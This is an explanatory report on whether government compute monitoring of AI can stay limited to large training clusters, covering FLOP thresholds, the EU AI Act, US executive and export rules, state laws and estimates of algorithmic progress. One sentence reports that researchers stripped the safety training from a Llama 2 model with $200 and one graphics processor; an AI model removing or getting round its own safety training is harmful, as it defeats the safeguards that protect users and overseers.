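# Whether compute monitoring can stay confined to large training clusters

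## What compute monitoring is and why it was expected to reach only a few clusters

Compute monitoring is official oversight of the chips and data centers that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. "Compute" means both the processing that chips do and the stock of chips available to do it. A government might require developers to report training runs above a certain size, require cloud companies to check who rents large numbers of chips, keep a registry of where advanced chips are, or inspect the work done in data centers.

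Some critics of compute oversight fear that rules on AI chips would grow into surveillance of ordinary computing. Supporters often answer with the confinement claim, which is that oversight need reach only a few large training clusters and can stay there. They reason that the most capable AI systems come from a small number of very large, expensive and visible installations, so a government could watch those and leave everyone else's computers alone.

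### Compute, training and inference

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, in a fixed arrangement. In training, a developer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, with the weights unchanged.

Both consist mostly of arithmetic on decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A training run's size is its total FLOP, while a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip that performs 312 trillion FLOP per second, completes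 about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

Producing a single answer from a model, known as inference, takes a minute fraction of the compute used to train it. But a developer trains a model once and may then serve hundreds of millions of people with it, so total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that inference already used most AI compute. Amazon's cloud division had put inference at 90% of its workload, and Google had put it at 60% of its machine learning energy use. A large data center full of AI chips may therefore do no training at all.

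A cluster is a group of chips that work together as one system. Large training runs use clusters because no single chip could finish in a reasonable time. Developers usually keep a cluster's chips close together because sending data over long distances slows training.

### Why chips looked like the right thing to watch

AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, so they are hard to control once they are released or leaked. Sastry and colleagues argue for controlling AI through chips because chips have four properties that the other ingredients mostly lack.

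Large concentrations of chips are detectable. An Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that succeeded the A100, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A data center on that scale can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a power allocation. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds the hardware can refuse to let others use it, and a chip that is busy with one person's work cannot do another's at the same time. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and each has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. They also come from a concentrated supply chain. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

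Some of these properties don't depend on the number of chips. Thirty chips are as easy to count as thirty thousand, and their owner can restrict access to them just as well. Detectability weakens as the number shrinks, because it depends on the power supply, the cooling and the size of the building, and a small installation has little of any of these. If a limit were lowered, detectability would therefore be the first property to be lost.

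Even for the largest clusters, detecting the building is not enough to detect a training run. Sastry and colleagues note that most large data centers hold general-purpose hardware, and that an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site. They add that learning which models run inside requires the owner to monitor and report its customers' use. Two years later, Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

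The first guardrail against abuse that Sastry and colleagues recommend is to exclude small-scale compute and non-AI chips from governance altogether. They estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule that covered only those would leave nearly all computing unaffected. But they warn that consumer computing and the computing that concerns regulators may become harder to separate over time.

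### Thresholds on runs, clusters and customers

A rule meant for the largest users needs a threshold, which lawmakers can define in more than one way. A run threshold applies to the total FLOP of one training run. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set it at 10^26.

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defense of run thresholds, which they treat as a first filter. A developer can calculate a run's total compute in advance from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. Cheating is difficult because, with the same methods, using less compute produces a weaker model. But total compute is a crude guide to danger, because more compute only tends to reduce prediction errors, fewer errors only tend to mean more capability, and more capability only tends to mean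 more risk. They would therefore use the threshold to trigger notification, testing and perhaps some provisional precautions, and then use the test results to decide which safeguards a developer must keep.

The filter leaves out small developers because compute is expensive. At an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million. Sastry and colleagues likewise conclude that no consumer, university laboratory or start-up would be operating at 10^26. But this protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the FLOP a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the price of a given run falls tenfold in about seven years, and a fixed threshold will then cover developers it was designed to leave out.

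Proposals also differ on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, known as pre-training, and leave out later refinement such as fine-tuning, which usually took about 1% as much compute. The preamble to the EU's act also counts refinement and the production of synthetic training data. The choice matters more than the 1% figure implies, because improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite.

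A cluster threshold is instead set on the number or combined speed of connected chips, whatever their owner uses them for. The 2023 US order also had one, for clusters in a single data center with fast enough connections between the chips and a combined speed above 10^20 operations per second. Heim and Koessler point out that this kind of threshold applies to possessing the hardware, which can serve users as well as train models. A data center that only runs inference can therefore fall under it.

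Most AI developers rent their chips, so you can't tell who is using a cluster, or for what, from its owner or size. A customer threshold addresses this by setting how much chip capacity a data center may provide to one customer before it must identify or report that customer. Ansari describes a related proposal under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. The obvious way to evade this is to split the work among several providers, who would have to share information to catch it.

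### The four premises of the confinement claim

For oversight to stop at a few large training clusters and remain there, four things have to be true:

1. Dangerous capability needs very large training runs.
2. Runs of that size need conspicuous clusters.
3. Control at the training stage is enough.
4. Authorities will leave the threshold where it is.

A good deal of evidence links danger to very large training runs, at least for general-purpose models. Researchers have found that prediction errors fall smoothly as compute rises, and developers have invested heavily on the basis of this pattern. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. They concede that specialized models are an exception. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task after a training run of less than 10^23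 FLOP. Researchers also stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with only $200 and one graphics processor. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance cannot reliably reach work on such a small scale.

The main dispute is whether the premise will keep holding for general models. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that better training methods will let developers build catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than the threshold allows. He argues that authorities will therefore have to lower the threshold, and that developers will eventually be able to build such models on clusters too small for anyone to be monitoring. He writes that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics processor were ever enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal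 to build rule-enforcing safeguards into AI chips, accepts the same trend but argues that better methods also help large runs, so whoever has the most compute will very likely stay ahead. Oversight could then follow the moving frontier rather than a fixed level of ability.

The disagreement is about what makes a model dangerous. If a model is dangerous because it is ahead of everyone else's defenses, oversight can stay with the largest runs indefinitely. If it becomes dangerous at some absolute level of capability, such as being able to help an amateur make a pathogen, that level gets cheaper to reach every year, however far the frontier has advanced. Both kinds of danger seem possible, and the second is enough to cast doubt on the premise that monitoring can stay confined to a few large clusters.

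The assumption that frontier training needs conspicuous clusters is better supported, for now. The blogger Scott Alexander defends it in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), an essay on Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to register and inspect chip factories, chip buyers and data centers. He reports that the largest successful training run spread over separate sites had reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that it still used AI chips. Under Plan A's estimate, a frontier run on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could enlist in secret. But Alexander grants that if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, governments might have to cap and tax it, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Although these measures would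 fall well short of monitoring what people do on their laptops, they would regulate consumer devices to keep the data center rules effective. The estimate also covers only frontier runs, not dangerous runs that need a few hundred chips.

The supporters' own arguments do not show that control at training is enough. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why governments cannot rely on regulating deployment alone. Running a copy of a model takes little compute, so once the weights are published or stolen, nobody can find all the copies. And a single use can do wide damage, as when a model designs a pathogen and the design then spreads. These are good reasons to act at the training stage, but they are also reasons to expect trouble whenever a model gets past it, and Sastry and colleagues expect any regime to include rules on deployment. Plan A, as Alexander's essay describes it, tries to address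 this at the training stage by banning new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, after 2030, but it does not try to track down the ones already in circulation.

Hardly anyone defends a fixed threshold. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review their thresholds at least once a year, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that a threshold should come with a mechanism for updating it. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower thresholds as training becomes more efficient, and to raise them if models above the line turn out to be harmless or if falling prices bring in developers who cannot handle the regulatory burden. All of them expect thresholds to change, so for them, whether monitoring stays confined to large clusters depends on whether the thresholds rise or fall.

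### Converting FLOP into chips

In announcing their 2026 paper *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that every policy may have a breakdown point, a number of FLOP or chips below which a training run is too small to police. This is a middle position between the view that enforcement is only a matter of political will and the view that nobody can stop technical progress. Converting run thresholds into hardware helps show where the breakdown point might lie.

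The number of chips needed is the run's total FLOP divided by the FLOP one chip can do in the time available. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 40% of peak is a reasonable working figure. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, one H100 therefore does 10^15 x 0.4 x 7.776 million, or about 3.1 x 10^21 FLOP. The table's power column uses Sastry and colleagues' figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, and leaves out cooling, storage and networking.

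| Size of training run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days at 40% utilization | Power drawn by the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | about 32,000 | about 41 megawatts |
| 10^25 | about 3,200 | about 4.1 megawatts |
| 10^24 | about 320 | about 410 kilowatts |
| 10^23 | about 32 | about 41 kilowatts |

The chip counts depend on the assumed utilization and run length. At the 30% utilization that Sastry and colleagues use for their cost estimate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 43,000 chips instead of 32,000. Run length matters more, since a developer willing to wait twice as long needs half the chips. A run threshold can therefore be converted into a cluster threshold only for a given run length. The 10^20 operations per second in the 2023 US order correspond to about 100,000 H100s at the speed used here, enough to finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A developer with a third as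 many chips could complete the same run in three months without owning a cluster that the order required it to report.

The top row is the kind of site the confinement claim is based on, an industrial site that uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. The bottom row is four servers, which would draw about as much power as a few dozen homes. Their chips would cost about $1.3 million at the $40,000 per H100 quoted in Alexander's essay.

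## The thresholds in force and which way they have moved

The United States adopted its first compute threshold in 2023, the European Union adopted one the next year, and several US states followed. These thresholds mostly require developers to tell the public or an official what they are doing. In November 2026, a US export rule added a different kind of threshold, set at about 760 H100s, which helps determine who may rent chips. The 2023 US order had required companies to report clusters of about 100,000 H100s. Whether the new figure amounts to a lower threshold depends on what each threshold counts and what duty it carries.

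### The 2023 executive order

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report to the Commerce Department. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report its training activities, its protections against theft of the weights and the results of its safety tests. A company that acquired or held a cluster faster than 10^20 FLOP per second had to report the cluster's location and total computing power if the chips were in one data center and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second.

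The order that set the first US threshold also set one a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Four servers could complete a run of that size in 90 days, and the order relied on developers to report their own runs.

The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date, and the numbers above applied until the Secretary did so. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports. The proposal kept the 10^26 and 10^20 thresholds but raised the minimum link speed to more than 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters that the order covered. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty before the department had finished the rule.

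### The European Union's two numbers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The rules for general-purpose models apply from August 2, 2025, and enforcement starts a year later, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

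A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can argue that the model is not dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many people use it. The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. The law lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Heim and Koessler's reasoning implies that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

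EU legislators amended the act in 2026. The European Parliament briefing describes two kinds of change, later deadlines for high-risk AI systems and some new prohibitions, and neither affects the compute threshold.

The Commission uses a second, lower number as an indication of which models count as general-purpose. Under its guidelines of July 2025, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Its provider must then keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties concern documents about a model on the market, and nobody inspects hardware to enforce them. The Commission's consultation paper in April 2025 had suggested 10^22, so the number rose tenfold before anyone had to comply with it.

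### The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced

US export law measures hardware in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works faster on shorter, less precise numbers.

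The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, based its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 on this measure. The rule would have required a license to export advanced chips to any country. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), close allies would have had a general exception, many other countries could have expected approval up to a national cap, and the most sensitive countries could have expected refusal.

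The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) included two TPP thresholds that limited the rule's burden. An exception for small orders let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. The White House put that at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The exception for allies required a supplier to send the bureau the buyer's signed certification only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

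The rule also set a threshold for training runs. It controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, without any amendment to the rule. Few other compute rules adjust in this way.

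On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when a new rule formally removed the country tiers, the control on model weights and the small-order exception. The new rule kept the worldwide US controls on chips that foreign factories make with US technology, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

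### State laws with revenue tests

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, returned to the federal order's threshold of 10^26. The count includes compute later used for fine-tuning and other changes to the model. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

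New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. Governor Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The final version uses a revenue test of $500 million and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois SB 315 likewise pairs a compute threshold with a revenue test.

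As compute gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed compute threshold for training runs. A revenue test keeps the main duties from reaching most of them, since few would have revenue of half a billion dollars, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. Newsom raised a similar objection in 2024, when he vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He later signed a law with the same compute threshold and lighter duties.

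California and New York set their compute thresholds in statute, so changing them would require legislation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Before this rule, a company based in China could not legally buy the most advanced US chips, but it could apparently rent time on them in another country. The bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as sales to China dwindled.

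The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and about a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models. These are rough model estimates, which ChinaTalk calls illustrative.

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on November 16, 2026. The Federal Register published it three days later as document 2026-23529. The rule took effect on publication, with public comments open until January 19, 2027. Following a recent executive order, it uses "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a summary dated December 3, mentions no amendment.

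A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies based in a restricted country. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, all under US arms embargoes, plus Macau. The list includes China, which matters most here, as well as Russia, Iran and North Korea.

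The limit covers capacity at one data center or across "linked" ones that share work as a single system, so a provider cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's capacity across connected sites. It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer group or to all covered companies combined. Katten advises data centers to track each customer group against the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes counting the access that covered companies receive at a data center, which could mean adding them all together. On that reading, ten Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would together exceed the limit, though each is far below it.

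#### How much compute the limit allows

Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of 15,800 gives about 760 chips. By the power figure used earlier, their servers would draw about one megawatt, against 41 for a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilization, 760 H100s deliver

760 x 10^15 x 0.4 = about 3.0 x 10^17 FLOP per second.

In a year they could complete about 9.6 x 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, and in 90 days about 2.4 x 10^24. The near match may be a coincidence, and it depends on training with 16-bit numbers. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for much of their training. At the same utilization, a customer training entirely in 8 bits would pass 10^25 in a little over six months.

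The limit is on total chip speed, so it takes fewer chips to reach it with each new generation. The B200, a Blackwell chip one generation newer than the H100, has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit.

The deals that prompted the rule were far larger than its limit of 760 H100s. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials raised concerns. A limit of 10,000 H100s would also have covered that lease. The lower limit makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from small rentals, and it covers uses that need fewer chips than frontier training.

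#### Training and inference alike

The limit applies to computing capacity, regardless of how the customer uses it. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the aim is to keep restricted companies from getting enough computing power for the "training or running" of advanced models, so the limit covers inference by design. ChinaTalk notes that the limit is low enough to cover large inference deployments, and that a Chinese company would need compute to serve many users even with a copied or stolen model.

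Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers data centers whose customer is based somewhere unrestricted but trains models for, or provides them to, a restricted company. For example, a French start-up that rented 1,000 H100s and sold access to its model in China could create a licensing problem for the company that supplied the data center's chips.

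The rule also applies after chips are delivered. If a data center that bought its chips for other customers later begins to serve a restricted company above the limit, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer that requires a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this holds even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already providing such access have 90 days from publication, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

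#### Checks on customers

Suppliers must do most of the checking. A supplier must find out how the data center screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the bureau will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Under US export law, "knowledge" already includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes, so not asking does not protect a supplier.

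Data centers therefore have to screen many more customers than could ever need a license, because they cannot tell that a customer is unrestricted until they find out who owns it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Hindustan Times that the screening could be as simple as collecting basic customer information, much of which companies should already have. That seems right for an ordinary corporate customer but less plausible for a reseller, or for a customer whose own clients might be Chinese, because the data center then has to learn about people it has no contract with.

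The rule separately requires suppliers to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert them to restricted companies. This applies whatever the chips' use and regardless of the 12,000,000 TPP limit. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but other firms' summaries and the rule's own opening summary list only the five. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review, the reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the products, their TPP and the quantity. Over time, the bureau could build something close to a registry of the chips that US companies hold in those countries.

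#### The exception for recommender systems

No license is needed if a restricted company uses the capacity only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop or chooses the next video on a social network. The system may only rank, filter or suggest, and Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exception does not cover systems that contain generative models. The supplier must tell the bureau who the customer is, how much TPP it gets and what checks the supplier made.

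The exception could be large. ChinaTalk quotes Chris McGuire warning that a broad reading would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". It also reports that DayOne, which runs the two biggest data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If the bureau accepted that most of this capacity served recommendations, much of the rented compute could stay where it is.

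The exemption narrows the rule on paper, but it also makes the rule more intrusive. Checking the TPP limit requires only a count of chips and the name of the customer. But confirming that the customer uses those chips only to rank videos requires knowing what software they run, because the same hardware can train a language model. The rule relies on the supplier's report for this, and the bureau decides how closely to check the reports.

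Katten found that the rule's preamble lets data centers serving recommender systems continue for only 90 days before they need a license, which conflicts with the exception in the rule's text.

#### Doubts about enforcement

It is unclear whether the bureau has the legal power to do all this. Fedasiuk told the Hindustan Times that the Commerce Department considered controlling the provision of computing power in the mid-2000s, but its legal office concluded that the department lacked the authority. More recently, the bureau supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have granted that authority, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that the bureau thought it needed a new law.

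The bureau now argues that some rentals were illegal all along. Since 2023 its rules have restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, and it reads those words as covering a data center where a Chinese company uses more than half the compute. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Many of them had relied on its earlier advice about cloud services, so a court challenge would not be surprising.

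The rule also doesn't currently cover data centers inside the United States. ChinaTalk observes that a Chinese company could rent in Virginia, though it expects the government to address this. Chinese companies could also get access through intermediaries. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Companies can be set up to hide the real customer, so a rule that relies on customers' stated identities can work only as well as the checks on such companies.

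The Bureau of Industry and Security's willingness to enforce the rule is also uncertain. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The bureau will decide applications case by case and has published no factors for doing so. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops would set the country's frontier compute back by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Uncertainty about how much rented compute the rule will stop accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

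### Which thresholds moved

The table leaves out Illinois, whose law follows the same pattern as California's and New York's.

| Measure | Threshold | Main duty | Who can change it | Movement by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological data; clusters of 10^20 FLOP per second | Report to the Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce | Repealed January 2025 |
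| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify, test and reduce risks | Commission, by delegated act | None |
| EU guidelines (2025) | 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | Documentation | Commission | Up from 10^22 in consultation |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | 26,900,000 TPP a year per buyer; 10^26 FLOP for weights | Export license | Bureau of Industry and Security | Never enforced; repealed November 2026 |
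| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP; revenue of $500 million for most duties | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Legislature | None |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 FLOP; revenue of $500 million | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Legislature | Revenue test replaced a spending test |
| Remote-access rule (2026) | 12,000,000 TPP | Export license | Bureau of Industry and Security | New, with an exception for recommender systems |

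None of these governments appears to have lowered a compute threshold after adopting it. The only number that changed, the Commission's indicative figure, went up. The US government repealed two sets of thresholds, including the only one that required companies to report a cluster regardless of its use. The main exemptions, for companies with less revenue and for recommender systems, also narrow the rules.

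The case that thresholds are falling therefore rests on new rules with lower numbers, above all the limit of 12,000,000 TPP, or 760 H100s. WilmerHale calls this limit notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much without a license. But the Diffusion Rule's figure limited how many chips a buyer could import in a year, under an exception that companies based in arms-embargoed countries could not use. The new figure limits how much computing power those companies may rent, which had seemed to be unrestricted. Most other buyers, meanwhile, no longer face the worldwide license requirement.

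Comparing the export rule with California's law would mislead even more. SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 to pick out the few developers whose models could be the most dangerous, and requires them to explain their precautions. If that number is somewhat too high, the public learns less about some models. The export rule is meant to deny computing power to particular companies, and a high limit would let them build up a large total from several small rentals. That is a reason to set the limit low even if nobody believes that 760 chips are dangerous in themselves. For the question of whether monitoring can stay confined to large clusters, a threshold would count as lowered only if the same duty came to cover the same kinds of people at a smaller scale. Some proposals, including a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would set much lower thresholds than any of these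 laws, but no government has adopted any of them.

The remote-access rule still counts against part of the confinement claim. It applies to clusters that draw about a megawatt, covers inference as well as training, and requires data centers to find out who owns their customers. It is also easier to tighten than the others. California's legislature would have to pass a bill, and the European Commission would have to wait for possible objections. The bureau put this rule into force on the day of publication and invited comments afterwards, and it can extend the license requirement to particular suppliers by notifying them.

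## How better algorithms push the training threshold down

A run threshold is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and developers keep learning to get more out of the same number of operations. In 2020, OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3, an early large language model. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Cheaper chips explain part of such a drop, but they don't change how many FLOP a run takes. Better training methods and data reduce that number, so a model that once needed a run above the threshold can later come from a run below it.

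### How fast the threshold would have to fall

Suppose a government sets its threshold at the compute needed for some dangerous capability, and the compute needed then falls by a factor g each year. After one year a developer needs 1/g as much, after two years 1/g^2, and so on. To keep catching the same capability, the threshold has to follow:

T(t) = T0 / g^t

T0 is the original threshold and t is the time in years. The threshold falls a hundredfold in log 100 / log g years. The table gives results for four values of g from published estimates, starting at 10^26 FLOP. The last column uses the same assumptions as the earlier chip conversion (90 days at 40% utilization), under which a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s.

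| Yearly factor g | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Years from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 6.3 | about 3,600 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | about 900 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.5 | about 130 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.7 | about 9 |

The second column shows how long the European threshold of 10^25 would take to fall to 10^23, the size of a training run that four servers can complete in 90 days.

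At g = 3, a legislature that revised its threshold every two years would have to divide it by nine each time. At g = 60, training that now fills an industrial site would fit on little more than one server after two years. That is hard to believe, which is a reason not to extend the fastest estimates very far. The formula assumes that g is the same every year, for runs of every size and for every developer, and the evidence for each assumption is weak.

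### Where the estimates of g come from

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. They fitted a statistical model to language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The paper covered only pre-training, so it is best read as an estimate of past progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by a researcher who worked on several of these estimates, puts the 95% range for the 2024 result at 1.5 to 64 on updated data. The essay also acknowledges that the paper assumed all developers had equally good methods at any one time, which is plainly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

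Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to solve a different problem, the shortage of tests that stay useful for long. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, stop telling models apart within a few years because the best models get nearly everything right. The researchers combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale that gives each model a capability score C. They then related the score to the model's training compute F:

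C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute when its methods stay the same, and b is the quality of those methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three Meta families, because models in a family share their data and methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of better methods raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

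The estimate of k rests on only twelve models, and small errors in it make a large difference because k is in the exponent. The Llama 2 family alone gives a g of about 4, the Llama 3.1 family gives about 20, and the whole range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, their central figure rose to 9. A regulator should care more about that number, because the developer who reaches a capability with the least compute is the most likely to stay under a threshold.

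Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, directly measured the fall in the least training compute needed to reach a given capability in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He chose several levels on a widely used index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, he found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, then fitted a line through them. The median g across levels was 16. A weighted average that favored higher levels and better-documented ones was about 60. As a check, he compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one outperformed the older with about a tenth of the compute, which implies a rate of roughly 40× per year.

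The results for individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, thought this spread suggested the method was unreliable. He suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result, since later models could easily beat them. When Scher reran the numbers without them, the weighted figure fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks and newer models do more of their work during inference. But he agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for this kind of catching up. For the following year, Scher forecast a factor of 20 and Shah about 13.

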